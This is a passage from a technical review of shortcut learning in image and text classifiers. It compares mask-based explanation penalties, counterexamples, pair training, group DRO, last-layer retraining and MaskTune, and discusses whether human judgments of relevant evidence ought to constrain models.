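Datasets often record attributes that could act as shortcuts, such as a patient's sex. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) uses these records to locate a shortcut without masks. Its method, OSCAR, compares three models: the one under test, a reference model trained for the same task on data where the attribute is balanced across the labels, and a model trained to predict the attribute.

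For each model, OSCAR averages the attribution within each region of an image and ranks the regions. It then takes each region's median rank over the test set, which gives one list of ranks per model: $R_T$ for the tested model, $R_B$ for the balanced one and $R_A$ for the attribute predictor. Regressing $R_T$ and $R_A$ on $R_B$ leaves the residuals $e_T$ and $e_A$, the parts of the two rankings that the balanced model does not account for. The main measure is their correlation,

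$$\rho = \mathrm{Corr}(e_T, e_A).$$

If a hair-colour model and a gender model both rank the jaw much higher than expected from the balanced model, the jaw raises $\rho$. Multiplying the two models' standardized residuals for each region gives a map of where the shortcut probably lies.

Achara and colleagues trained models on 10,000 images, only 50 of which broke the link between attribute and label. With a ResNet-50, $\rho$ was 0.96 for hair colour and gender in face photographs, and 0.91 for fluid around the lungs and sex in chest X-rays. As they added images that broke the link, $\rho$ fell below zero for the faces and towards zero for the X-rays. But a simple classifier could predict gender from the face model's internal features about as well when the model's training data was balanced (AUC 0.97) as when it was biased (AUC 0.98). Evidence that a model encodes an attribute is therefore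 not enough to conclude that the model uses it.

OSCAR replaces masks with other requirements. Someone must already suspect the attribute and have labels for it, and the images must line up so that a given region shows the same thing in each. Training the reference model requires balanced data, and a developer with enough balanced data could use the reference model instead. The map also describes the whole dataset, so it can't follow a tag that moves between corners. On the chest X-rays, the results suggested that the sex signal was spread over much of the image, which would leave no small region to mark.

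### How few masks can be enough

Once the shortcut is known, a small number of masks can be enough. Ross and colleagues had to annotate 5% of the Toy Colors examples, or about 1,000 images. When they made sure every training batch contained annotated images, 50 were enough to switch the network to the other rule.

The makeup of the batches matters because an unannotated image adds nothing to the penalty. With 50 annotated images among roughly 20,000 and random batches of 256, more than half the batches would contain no annotated images and would train the network with cross-entropy alone. Including annotated images in every batch also raises the average weight of the penalty, so a larger $\lambda_1$ might achieve part of the same effect.

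Friedrich and colleagues trained models with random subsets of the masks for Decoy MNIST and its clothing version, which each have 60,000 training images. RRR needed only a few dozen masks to overcome the grey square. Training on corrected copies of images needed considerably more, probably because each copy adds only one image to a dataset whose originals all still contain the shortcut. With RRR, a developer can give a few masks more influence by raising the penalty weight.

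Ghitu and colleagues seem to contradict this result. They also reduced the share of Decoy MNIST images with masks, and RRR's worst-group accuracy fell rapidly, while the accuracy of R4's certified form did not. They conclude that R4 can work with masks on 20% of the training examples.

But they lowered the weight decay in proportion to the share of masks, so RRR lost smoothing as well as annotations. Given how strongly RRR depended on weight decay in their other tests, the weaker smoothing may explain much of its decline. The certified form used no weight decay, so this change did not affect it.

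A separate test reduced the number of images and masks together. RRR again did badly with little data, while the certified form lost less than 10% of its accuracy on Decoy MNIST and on skin images with similar squares.

Small numbers of masks have also helped with photographs. Rao and colleagues, for example, improved results on Waterbirds using boxes on only 1% of the training images. Boxes around birds are harder to learn from than masks on a grey square, because the birds and their backgrounds vary from image to image, while a network that learns to ignore a grey square in one corner has learned most of what it needs to ignore the others.

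### Incomplete and misplaced masks

People sometimes draw masks that miss part of a shortcut or mark the wrong place. Friedrich and colleagues simulated both mistakes. Their incomplete masks covered only the top half of the grey square, and their misplaced masks covered a small rectangle that touched neither the square nor the clothing. The table shows the change in test accuracy on the clothing images, in percentage points, compared with a network trained without correction. It leaves out HINT, whose masks mark the clothing rather than the square.

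| Method | Whole square | Top half | Misplaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRR | +31.1 | +24.2 | +1.4 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | +20.3 | +12.4 | +7.9 |
| Influence functions (RBR) | +29.3 | +16.0 | −37.3 |
| CDEP | +18.4 | +16.8 | +12.2 |
| Counterexamples | +29.4 | +3.4 | −1.2 |

They describe incomplete and correct masks as nearly equivalent. This holds for RRR on the digits, where the gains were 19.6 and 19.9 points, but on the clothing images RRR scored seven points lower with half a mask than with a correct one, and RBR scored 13 points lower.

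It is surprising that masking only the top half of the square works, because the bottom half has the same brightness and the network could use those unmarked pixels instead. This may be difficult for a convolutional network because its filters cover several neighbouring pixels and apply the same weights everywhere. A filter that responds to the unmarked half will usually respond to the marked half too, so the penalty acts on it. This would not hold for a shortcut that has a copy far from the mask or looks different outside it.

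Counterexamples lose most of their benefit because each corrected copy still shows half the square. A misplaced mask wastes the annotator's time but does little harm with RRR, while with RBR it can ruin the model.

Ghitu and colleagues varied the number of masks and corrupted them in several ways, and concluded that quality matters more than quantity. This result and the small numbers of masks that have sufficed elsewhere favor collecting a few hundred careful masks over thousands of rough ones.

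### What annotation costs

The programs that planted the squares also produced their masks, so these experiments do not measure how long annotation takes a person. *Machine Learning from Explanations* gives crowd-worker prices of 1.2 cents to label an image and 3.6 cents to draw a box. A label and a box together cost four times as much as a label alone, so boxes save money only if they reduce the number of images needed by more than a factor of four.

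The paper tests this with a method that rewards the model for using relevant evidence. Its masks mark the part of the image that justifies the label, and an added layer learns to make the full image's features resemble those of the marked part. The tasks include distinguishing simple drawings of foxes and cats by head shape, and telling whether a triangle points up or down. The accuracies below are averages over 30 models, and the costs are calculated from the two prices.

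| Task | Labels only | Labels and boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Fox or cat, smaller sets | 500 images, 75.4%, $6.00 | 100 images, 79.9%, $4.80 |
| Fox or cat, larger sets | 1,500 images, 88.1%, $18.00 | 500 images, 87.4%, $24.00 |
| Triangles | 500 images, 86.3%, $6.00 | 100 images, 87.4%, $4.80 |

The paper concludes that asking for explanations is more cost-efficient than collecting more data. At these prices, that holds for the smaller sets but not for the larger fox and cat sets, where boxes reduced the number of images needed only threefold. Boxes are more worthwhile when images are scarce, as with a rare disease, because more patients can't be found quickly at any price.

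The case for box annotations is even stronger when the training data contain a shortcut. In one experiment, the researchers added a square whose position revealed the label. Ordinary training then reached 62.0% accuracy on clean fox and cat images with 50 training images and 60.1% with 1,000. The extra images didn't help because they contained the same shortcut. With boxes, accuracy was about 73% at both sizes.

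RRR helped much less on small datasets. It rarely beat ordinary training on the drawings. On 60 photographs of two similar bird species, it reached 74.9%, compared with 68.4% for ordinary training, but both figures varied by about 18 points between runs.

The researchers also tried explaining only the rarer class. They trained networks on 100 fox and cat images, ten of them foxes, and tested them on heads without bodies. Accuracy was 57.3% with no explanations, 64.2% with the ten foxes explained and 65.7% with all 100 images explained. For 50 triangles, explaining the five in the rarer class raised accuracy from 57.3% to 61.8%, while explaining all 50 raised it to 79.9%. Starting with the rarer class is therefore reasonable when few explanations can be collected, but it doesn't always capture most of the benefit.

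Marking a known, visible shortcut also appears affordable at crdowdsourcing prices. For Rieger and colleagues' skin-cancer dataset, having workers identify which of the 21,654 images contain a patch would cost about $260, and having them draw one box in each of the roughly 9,700 that do would cost about $350. The work would be much more expensive if only a radiologist could recognize the shortcut.

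### Making masks automatically

A program can often produce masks more cheaply than people can, but its mistakes tend to be systematic.

Rieger and colleagues' rule marks colours unlike Caucasian skin. Writing it took some effort, but applying it to another image takes almost none. The rule would miss a skin-coloured plaster, and on a patient with darker skin it would mark healthy skin as irrelevant. Friedrich and colleagues point out that the dataset shows only Europeans with lighter skin, so its results don't carry over to other patients. Ghitu and colleagues call the masks in their version of the dataset noisy and partial.

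Word lists do the same job for text. They miss misspellings, new slang and words that stand in for a listed name, such as the name of a neighbourhood where most residents belong to one group. They also mark a word whatever its meaning, so a list that contains "black" would mark it in "a black car".

Salient ImageNet reduces annotation by having people label a network's internal features instead of individual images. For each class, annotators look at the images that most strongly activate a feature and decide whether it responds to the object or to something that merely appears with it. The feature's activation map then provides a rough mask for every other image in the class. If annotators judge five features for a class of 1,000 images, they make five decisions instead of drawing 1,000 masks.

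However, one wrong decision then affects the whole class, and there is no right decision for a feature that responds to both a bird and the water around it. The procedure can find shortcuts nobody had suspected, but only if the network represents them in one of the inspected features and a person can recognize them.

A vision-language model, which learns from images with captions, can produce masks from a short text prompt. The developer enters "a photo of a bird" and computes which parts of each image contribute most to its match with the text. One prompt can cover a whole dataset. But the resulting map is an attribution, with the weaknesses of any heat map. The vision-language model may also have learned from its captions to associate water with birds, so the mask could permit the same shortcut that the developer wants to remove. Prompts also don't help with shortcuts that have no name,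 such as the faint traces that a hospital's equipment leaves in its X-rays.

Segmentation models, which outline objects, give much sharper edges than either kind of heat map. An outline also excludes the surrounding skin that fills 21% of even a tight box around a round lesion. However, segmentation models don't determine which evidence is relevant. For example, marking everything outside the lungs as irrelevant would not stop a network from using features inside the lungs that reveal which hospital an image came from.

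A person should check a random sample of the masks, however they were produced. If 100 sampled masks contain no mistakes, the overall error rate is probably below 3%. But if patients with darker skin make up 2% of the dataset, a sample of 100 will include about two of them, and a masking rule that fails on all such patients could pass the check. The sample should therefore include enough examples from each group on which the rule might fail.

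## When is it better to mask inputs, add counterexamples or train on groups?

Masking the input is the simplest remedy when a developer can remove the shortcut from every image, in training and in use. If the shortcut will still be visible in use, training on images in which it varies has usually worked better than deleting it. Some shortcuts, such as a person's gender when the task is to name their hair colour, have no region to cut out. For these, methods that compare groups of examples give the best results, but they need some examples in which the shortcut points to the wrong answer.

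### Removing the shortcut from the input

Input masking replaces the marked region with something neutral, such as a grey rectangle. It needs no gradients or penalty weight and works with any kind of model.

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on several versions of Waterbirds. They tested each network on ordinary images and on images with the bird on a plain grey background. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

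| Training images | Tested with backgrounds | Tested on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background unrelated to the bird | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% of images | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in every image | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey background only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Masking the test images raised accuracy from 38.4% to 94.0% without any retraining. The network had learned to recognize the birds but relied too much on the background.

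Masking only the training images worked much less well. The network was trained only on images with greyed-out backgrounds, so it had not learned to ignore real ones, and its accuracy fell to 75.2% when they returned. Training on varied backgrounds gave 91.9%. If a developer can't mask images when the model is in use, varying the background in training is therefore better than removing it, even though foreground-only training beat the attribution losses that Dembinsky and colleagues tested.

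The mask itself can also become a clue to the label. In the skin-cancer data, only benign images have coloured patches, so painting a grey box over every patch would make the box a perfect sign of a benign lesion. Painting similar boxes on the same share of the malignant images would remove this clue.

Even masking with a uniform blank may bias a network's prediction. Kirichenko and colleagues also used images with a harder picture in the bottom half and a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half as the shortcut. They point out that an empty top half may push a network toward the class paired with 1, because a 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0.

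### Changing the shortcut and keeping the label

A counterexample is a copy of a training example that changes the shortcut but keeps the label. In the method that Friedrich and colleagues compared with explanation penalties, a person marks the misleading region, and a program fills it with random values, a chosen alternative or the same region from another image of the same class. This last option doesn't help when the shortcut perfectly predicts the label, because the replacement contains the same shortcut. Taking the region from an image of a different class avoids this problem.

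Counterexamples can reveal that a model relies on a feature even when the input gradient doesn't show it. In the earlier cubic example, the gradient was zero at both training values of $s$. However, if we copy a training example, change $s$ from 1 to −1 and keep the label, the model's cross-entropy on the copy is 4.02, so training on it would push the model strongly to change.

However, the original images still contain the shortcut. Suppose we add one copy of each Decoy MNIST image, with the square's brightness chosen at random from the ten levels. The square then matches the digit in all the originals and a tenth of the copies, or 55% of the images. A white square appears with 55% of the zeros and only 5% of each other digit, so it still helps a model identify zeros that are hard to read. Dropping the originals, or making many copies of each, would weaken this association.

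Friedrich and colleagues kept the original images in the training set, and on the clothing images counterexamples still came within two points of RRR's accuracy. They also measured how much of the square was highlighted in LIME explanations, which neither method had trained on. The share fell from 57.6% to 31.1% with counterexamples and to 27.4% with RRR. RRR also needed fewer masks, so it was slightly better on all three measures in this comparison. Counterexamples can still be used with models such as decision trees, which have no useful input gradient.

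Some shortcuts can't be changed without changing the right answer. In MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, words such as "never" are a sign that the second sentence contradicts the first. Deleting "never" can turn a contradiction into agreement, so a program that automatically makes edited copies of the examples will mislabel some of them.

### Training on pairs

In *Invariance Pair Guidance*, Surner, Khelil and Bothmann (2025) train on a small set of pairs alongside the ordinary training data. Each pair contains an original and an edited copy that differ only in the shortcut, such as the same bird on land and on water.

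Let $z_d$ be feature $d$ in the network's last hidden layer, and let $W_{kd}$ be its weight in the score for class $k$. The method records every contribution to every score,

$$R_{dk} = z_d\,W_{kd},$$

and penalizes the difference between the two members of each pair:

$$L_A = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i\in I}\lVert R_i - R'_i\rVert_F,$$

where $I$ is a batch of pairs and the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Comparing contributions is stricter than comparing scores. If changing the background raises one contribution by 3 and lowers another by 3, the score stays the same but $L_A$ does not ignore the change.

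A network could make $L_A$ zero by responding the same way to every image. A second term prevents this by requiring the contributions for examples of different classes to differ by at least a fixed margin.

Each training step makes one update to lower the pair loss and a second to lower the usual cross-entropy. If the predicted class differs within too many pairs, the method shrinks the second update's gradient to a fraction $\alpha$ of the length of the first's. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the second update is too small to undo the first. Surner and colleagues prove that the pair loss then falls at every step if the loss is smooth and convex and the steps are small, but these conditions may not hold for neural networks.

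Surner and colleagues tested the method on Waterbirds-100, where the background matches the bird in every training image. With 124 pairs, worst-group accuracy was 86.3%, compared with 37.9% for ordinary training. The best figure for Rao and colleagues' Energy loss was 56.1%, and a method that aligns attention with maps from a language-guided model reached 56.7%. Surner and colleagues took the figures for these last two methods from earlier papers.

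The amount of annotation doesn't explain the gap. Rao and colleagues had boxes for 1% of the images, or about 48, while 40 pairs were enough to reach 83.9%. But a pair contains more information than a box. Making a pair involved cutting out a bird and pasting it onto the other kind of background, so the training images included waterbirds on land. Training with the Energy loss included no such images. The result is strong evidence for using edited images when they are available, but it doesn't show that a penalty uses boxes poorly.

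Training on pairs also works for some shortcuts that share pixels with the relevant evidence. Surner and colleagues used a two-class version of coloured MNIST in which a quarter of the labels are wrong, which limits accuracy to 75%. The association between colour and label was reversed in the test images. Ordinary training reached 16.1% accuracy, the paired method 72.8%, and a network that saw only grey digits 73.1%. Converting the images to grey is a form of input masking and is far simpler, but it is suitable only if colour never matters to the task. The 72.8% may be slightly optimistic, since the researchers tuned the paired method on images split off from the reversed test set.

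Changing gender in photographs of faces was harder. An image generator prompted to change the person's gender while preserving their identity and hair colour also changed other things. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, worst-group accuracy rose from 47.8% to 74.7%, with a standard deviation of 8.1 points between runs. Group DRO, which needs no edited images, had reached 88.9%.

With equal batches of pairs and ordinary images, training takes about three times as long as usual. Using a quarter as many pairs per batch reduces this to about 1.5 times, with similar accuracy.

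### Training on groups

Group methods use a label for the shortcut in each example, such as "land" or "water", and leave the image unchanged. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimization) trains for the group where the model does worst:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big),$$

where $n_g$ is the number of examples in group $g$. A model that classifies birds by background has a high loss on waterbirds on land, so this objective penalizes it however rare those images are.

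Sagawa and colleagues keep a weight for each group because training on only one group at a time would be unstable. They multiply each weight by a factor that grows with the group's loss, rescale the weights to sum to 1, and use them to scale the model's updates. This adds less than 5% to the training time.

Group DRO fails if the network memorizes its training data, because the loss is then near zero in every group, including the worst one. On CelebA, group DRO and standard training both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% with ordinary settings. With weight decay a thousand times the usual strength, group DRO reached 86.7%, while standard training fell to 37.8%.

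Small groups are also easy to overfit. On Waterbirds with strong weight decay, accuracy on the smallest group was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training, while the gap for the largest group was 1.0 point. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training images in the group. With $C=2$, this adds 0.27 for the smallest group, which has 56 images, and 0.03 for the largest, which has 3,498. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

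A simpler method is to sample every group equally often. After tuning, its worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, not far below group DRO's 91.4% and 88.9%. On MultiNLI, it was only 64.8%, below both standard training (66.4%) and group DRO (77.7%).

Training on groups does not help if the shortcut matches the class in every training example. When every waterbird is on water, the group labels only repeat the class labels, and a model that uses the background has a low loss in every group in the data. Whether a developer can find exceptions depends on where the shortcut came from. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes shortcuts that exist in the world from those that arise when people collect a dataset. Waterbirds sometimes stand on land, so more photographs would eventually include exceptions. If one hospital supplied all the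 pneumonia cases, more images collected in the same way would not help, but images from healthy patients at that hospital would.

### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues found that networks often learn the relevant features even when they rely on a shortcut. Their method, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), therefore trains a network in the ordinary way, discards its last layer and trains a new one on a small set in which all groups are the same size. If $\phi(x)$ are the features that enter the last layer, and $\hat D$ is the balanced set, the second step is

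$$\min_{W,b}\;\frac{1}{|\hat D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\hat D}\ell\big(W\phi(x)+b,\,y\big)+\lambda\lVert W\rVert_1.$$

The features stay fixed, so this is only a logistic regression. The last term tends to set the weights on unneeded features to zero, and $\lambda$ is the only setting to tune.

The table gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy. The task in CivilComments is to classify online comments as toxic or neutral, and the shortcut is a mention of a demographic group, such as women or Muslims.

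| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% / 98.1% | 91.4% / 93.5% | 92.9% / 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% / 95.3% | 88.9% / 92.9% | 88.3% / 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% / 82.8% | 77.7% / 81.4% | 74.7% / 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% / 92.1% | 69.9% / 88.9% | 70.1% / 87.2% |

Last-layer retraining nearly matched group DRO while using group labels only for validation data, whereas group DRO also needs them for the whole training set. Developers who have group-labeled validation data usually use it to choose hyperparameters, and Kirichenko and colleagues argue that they should train on it too.

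Retraining the last layer can only reweight features the network has already learned. Suppose one feature records the bird plus the background, and another records the background alone. A new last layer can subtract the second from the first to isolate the bird. If the network has only the first feature, no choice of last-layer weights can separate the bird from the background.

An experiment on texture and shape shows this limit. When an object's shape suggested one class and its surface texture another, a network trained on ImageNet chose the shape's class in 21.4% of cases. Retraining its last layer on images without the original textures raised that share to 34.0%, but a network trained entirely on such images reached 81.4%.

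*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) found that, on medical data, deep feature reweighting (DFR) can improve worst-group accuracy but leaves the model susceptible to the shortcut. High worst-group accuracy therefore doesn't show that a model ignores the shortcut, which still has to be tested by swapping the shortcut and checking whether the prediction changes.

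### Hiding whatever the model uses first

MaskTune needs neither masks from people nor group labels. Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022), in *MaskTune*, train a network normally and compute a heat map $\mathcal A_i$ for each training image with a variant of Grad-CAM. They then black out the most important pixels,

$$\hat x_i = \mathbb{1}[\mathcal A_i\le \mu_i+2\sigma_i]\odot x_i,$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of the map. Finally, they train the network on the masked images for one more epoch at a low learning rate. More epochs or a higher rate made it forget useful features.

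On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 78.0%, compared with 47.2% for ordinary training. Other methods advertised as needing no group labels in training often rely on them to choose settings. One of these, Just Train Twice, gives more weight to examples that a first model misclassified. Its worst-group accuracy was 81.1% when settings were chosen with group labels and 40.6% when they were chosen without them.

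Accuracy on Waterbirds rose less, from 80.8% to 86.4%, while group DRO reached 89.3%. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues had first corrected the dataset by removing images that showed both kinds of bird and relabelling misclassified species. They attribute to these corrections the fact that ordinary training reached 80.8%, compared with the published 60%. But Kirichenko and colleagues got 74.9% with ordinary training on the uncorrected data, which suggests that much of the difference came from training settings.

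MaskTune cannot tell a shortcut from relevant evidence. If the network already recognizes a waterbird by its beak, the method hides the beak and may leave the water as the best remaining clue. The hope is that a model using more kinds of evidence will be more robust, even if some are misleading. The MaskTune paper also acknowledges that the method may fail when a camera or scanner slightly changes every pixel.

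### Comparisons with explanation penalties

Sagawa et al., Kirichenko et al. and Asgari Taghanaki et al. did not include an explanation penalty in their experiments. Liu and Avci tested their penalty on Wikipedia comments, which pose much the same problem as CivilComments, but the data and measures differ, so the results can't be ranked. A mask would be hard to draw on CelebA because hair that reveals a person's gender is also the evidence for hair colour.

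The evidence on edited images is more direct. In the X-ray, skin-cancer and photograph experiments described earlier, editing or leaving out training images usually came close to the best penalty or beat it, so it is worth trying before a penalty when the shortcut is easy to replace.

Text is different when the misleading word also matters in combination with others. For group names in abusive comments, penalties worked better than deletion.

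### Choosing by situation

In the table, a separable shortcut is one that a developer can remove or change without altering the relevant evidence. An exception is a real example in which the shortcut points to the wrong label.

| Shortcut | Group labels | Exceptions | Method to try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separable, and removable in use | Not needed | Not needed | Mask it in training and in use | The hole reveals the label |
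| Separable, but visible in use | None | None | Swap it between classes, as copies or pairs; use an explanation penalty if edits look unnatural | The shortcut also appears outside the edited region |
| Separable, but visible in use | Available | Some | Retrain the last layer; add edited copies if the smallest group is tiny | The features mix the shortcut with relevant evidence |
| Entangled | Whole training set | Some | Group DRO with strong regularization | The network memorizes the smallest group |
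| Entangled | Small held-out set | Enough to balance it | Retrain the last layer | The features mix the shortcut with relevant evidence |
| Entangled | None | Some | Label a small set and retrain the last layer, or use MaskTune if nobody can label it | MaskTune hides relevant evidence |
| Entangled | Any | None | Collect exceptions, or generate pairs | Generated images differ in other ways too |

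## Should human judgments of relevant evidence limit what a model may use?

A mask can express two different judgments. If an annotator marks the coloured patch beside a skin lesion, the penalty discourages the model from using one feature that people expect to mislead it in a clinic. If the annotator marks everything except the lesion, the penalty pushes the model towards the evidence a person would use, and away from signs in the surrounding skin, such as sun damage. RRR can do either, since only the mask differs, but the two uses need different justifications.

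Whether to forbid a feature depends on how reliable it will be where people use the model, which the developer has to predict. Suppose one model follows a shortcut and is right in a fraction $q$ of cases, while another uses only the intended evidence and is right in a fraction $r$. Forbidding the shortcut improves accuracy when $r > q$. If $r = 0.85$ and $q = 0.95$ in the training data, the shortcut model will score higher on a held-out test from the same source. If $r$ stays at 0.85 in use but $q$ drops to 0.60, forbidding the shortcut raises accuracy by 25 percentage points. If $q$ also stays the same, forbidding it lowers accuracy by 10 points. The developer can check this prediction by collecting data from the new setting.

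Prescribing which evidence a model may use requires a stronger claim, either that evidence outside the prescribed region won't help or that the model shouldn't use it even if it does.

### The case for constraint

Training data is often not enough to determine which rule is right. Ross and colleagues point out that general remedies, such as keeping the weights small, do not help when the data contain a subtle confound. More records from the same hospitals would not have corrected the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors could correct it because they knew how hospitals treat asthmatic patients. Such knowledge of how the data came about is a much better reason for a mask than an opinion about where a person would look.

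Ordinary training does not favor the evidence that people consider relevant. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) note in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that, to a classifier, a tail or ears are no more natural than any other equally predictive feature. If people want a model to rely on ears over other predictive features, they have to build that preference into the training.

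Another argument for limits is that people should be able to contest a model's decisions. Someone sent to prison can reasonably ask what the court based its decision on, and they can't contest a pattern that nobody can describe. On this view, a somewhat less accurate model may be preferable if people can state and defend its evidence. Chen and colleagues make the related point that annotations may help with auditing because they make a notion of acceptable evidence explicit. A penalty provides this benefit only if the model actually stops using the forbidden evidence.

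### Predictive features that people cannot see

The simplest objection to such a limit is that context is often good evidence. Boats, for example, are usually on water. Rao and colleagues' classifiers usually got slightly worse as their explanations moved into the boxes around the objects. Ilyas and colleagues raise a harder objection. Some of the features they studied are invisible to people, so no annotator could judge their relevance.

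They define a feature as a function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With labels $y$ of 1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0.$$

It is robustly useful if it still correlates with the label after the worst change $\delta$ from a permitted set $\Delta(x)$, which usually contains changes too small to notice:

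$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

For example, a feature $f$ is useful but not robust if $y\,f(x)$ averages 0.5 on ordinary images and a tiny change can always lower it by 0.8, because the worst-case average is then −0.3.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such features carry real information. They altered each training picture imperceptibly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a different class, then labeled it with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog might be labeled "cat". They trained new networks only on these apparently mislabeled pictures and tested them on unaltered pictures with correct labels.

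| Training pictures | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new class determined by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most convincing. If every dog in the training set is labeled "cat", a network that learned visible shapes would call ordinary dogs cats and get almost everything wrong. The 43.7% accuracy on ten classes must therefore come from patterns that people did not notice.

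However, the test pictures came from the same collections as the originals. The experiment shows that the invisible features generalize to new pictures of the same kind, but a hospital's metal token would also predict the label in new pictures from the same collection. The experiment does not show that the features would still predict the label in pictures from other sources.

Later papers also limit or reinterpret the finding. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) accepts that networks can learn from non-robust features, but describes other adversarial examples that exploit blind spots in one set of weights, a possibility Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that non-robust features may be easier to interpret than they appear, because some are small patterns entangled with visible ones. It distinguishes these from predictive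 patterns that are artifacts of the dataset, the kind a developer would want to forbid.

Ilyas and colleagues argue that models that are both robust and interpretable "will require explicitly encoding human priors into the training process", so they do not conclude that people should let models use any predictive feature. Training a model to withstand small changes to its input already encodes such a prior, because someone has to decide which changes count as small. They also warn that making a trained model's explanations look sensible can hide features the model uses. Their work therefore counts against assuming that the evidence people recognize is the only real evidence, but it supports constraining a model during training when people need to understand it.

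### Is an inscrutable feature real?

Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, asks whether science should rely on features that people find inscrutable, and answers that it depends. The riddle comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green, but it is also "grue", a made-up word for things that are green before some future date or blue after it. The observations fit both descriptions equally well, so they can't explain why people expect the next emerald to be green.

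W. V. Quine replied that evolution shaped people's sense of similarity, because tracking some properties helped their ancestors survive. This gives some reason to trust human judgment, but mainly about the kinds of things that mattered to those ancestors. Buckner sees little reason to trust it as much about protein folding. AlphaFold, a deep learning system, beat the best analytical models on 40 of 43 proteins in its first competition. Buckner speculates that its success may depend on patterns that span the whole protein chain and that people can't grasp.

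A predictive feature can still be an artifact. A lens flare in a photograph helps locate the sun, but its shape comes partly from the lens. Whether a feature counts as an artifact also depends on what the model is used for. The asthma pattern, for example, was useful to an insurer but dangerous for a doctor.

Buckner suggests two kinds of evidence that could help decide. One is triangulation, or checking whether many different methods find the same feature. Triangulation alone would not expose a hospital token, because any network trained on the same X-rays could find it, so the check also needs data from other hospitals. The other is intervention. Removing the token changes nothing about the patient, whereas a drug designed around a real folding pattern should change how the protein folds. Buckner adds that requiring control may be too strict, since scientists in some fields accept patterns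 that hold across many situations.

### Are models with human-like attention more accurate?

*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) compared the input gradients of 84 image classifiers with maps from ClickMe, an online game in which players revealed the parts of a picture they thought would help a partner recognize it. The researchers computed the rank correlation between each network's map and the players' average map and divided it by 0.66, the average correlation between the maps of two random halves of the players.

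The best-aligned network, DenseNet121, reached only 38% on this scale. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, alignment fell as accuracy rose. ConvNeXt, the most accurate at 85.8%, had an alignment of 22%, the same as a network with 63% accuracy. Only half the networks matched the players' maps better than a single map averaged over all the pictures did.

Either side could cite this trade-off, because the best networks may use good evidence that people overlook, or they may rely on shortcuts in ImageNet. Fel and colleagues consider the two explanations equally likely.

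They then trained four networks to match the players' maps, using the loss

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda_1\sum_i \Big\lVert \big[z(P_i(g))\big]^+ - \big[z(P_i(\phi))\big]^+\Big\rVert_2 + \lambda_2\sum_j\theta_j^2,$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy, $g$ is the input gradient and $\phi$ is the players' map. $P_i$ blurs and shrinks a map to one of several sizes, $z$ gives it a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the plus sign sets negative values to zero. This loss prescribes evidence, because it rewards the network for being most sensitive where people clicked.

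ViT's alignment rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its ImageNet accuracy improved by 4%. Two of the other networks had similar gains, while the accuracy of the fourth barely changed. Human-like attention therefore does not have to reduce accuracy.

The alignment score uses the same gradients as the training loss, so it is weak evidence that the networks changed what they rely on. A separate experiment gives stronger evidence. Fel and colleagues showed 199 people pictures with between 1% and 100% of the important pixels visible and gave them 550 milliseconds to decide whether each showed an animal. As more pixels appeared, the retrained ViT's accuracy rose much as people's did, although the loss had not trained it to do this. The ordinary ViT needed more of the picture.

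A control with shuffled maps would show whether the accuracy gain depended on where people clicked. A similar control showed that HINT's gains on visual questions did not depend on which regions people had marked. The accuracy figures come from ordinary ImageNet pictures, where any shortcuts still work. Fel and colleagues left other possible benefits, such as better visual reasoning, to future work.

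Chen and colleagues later found mixed results. On ImageNet-S, two losses that train a heat map to match object masks raised the share of images where ViT's explanation pointed to the object from 87% to about 91%, but lowered accuracy from 79.1% to between 70% and 71%. Chen and colleagues' own method barely changed either figure. So when explanations become more human-like, accuracy can rise or fall, depending on the loss.

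They also added random noise to the test images in a single run with two networks:

| Network | Training | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, noisy images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Ordinary fine-tuning | 60.8% | 60.0% |
| CLIP | Aligned with masks | 65.5% | 61.6% |
| ResNet-101 | Ordinary fine-tuning | 40.6% | 12.2% |
| ResNet-101 | Aligned with masks | 55.9% | 45.7% |

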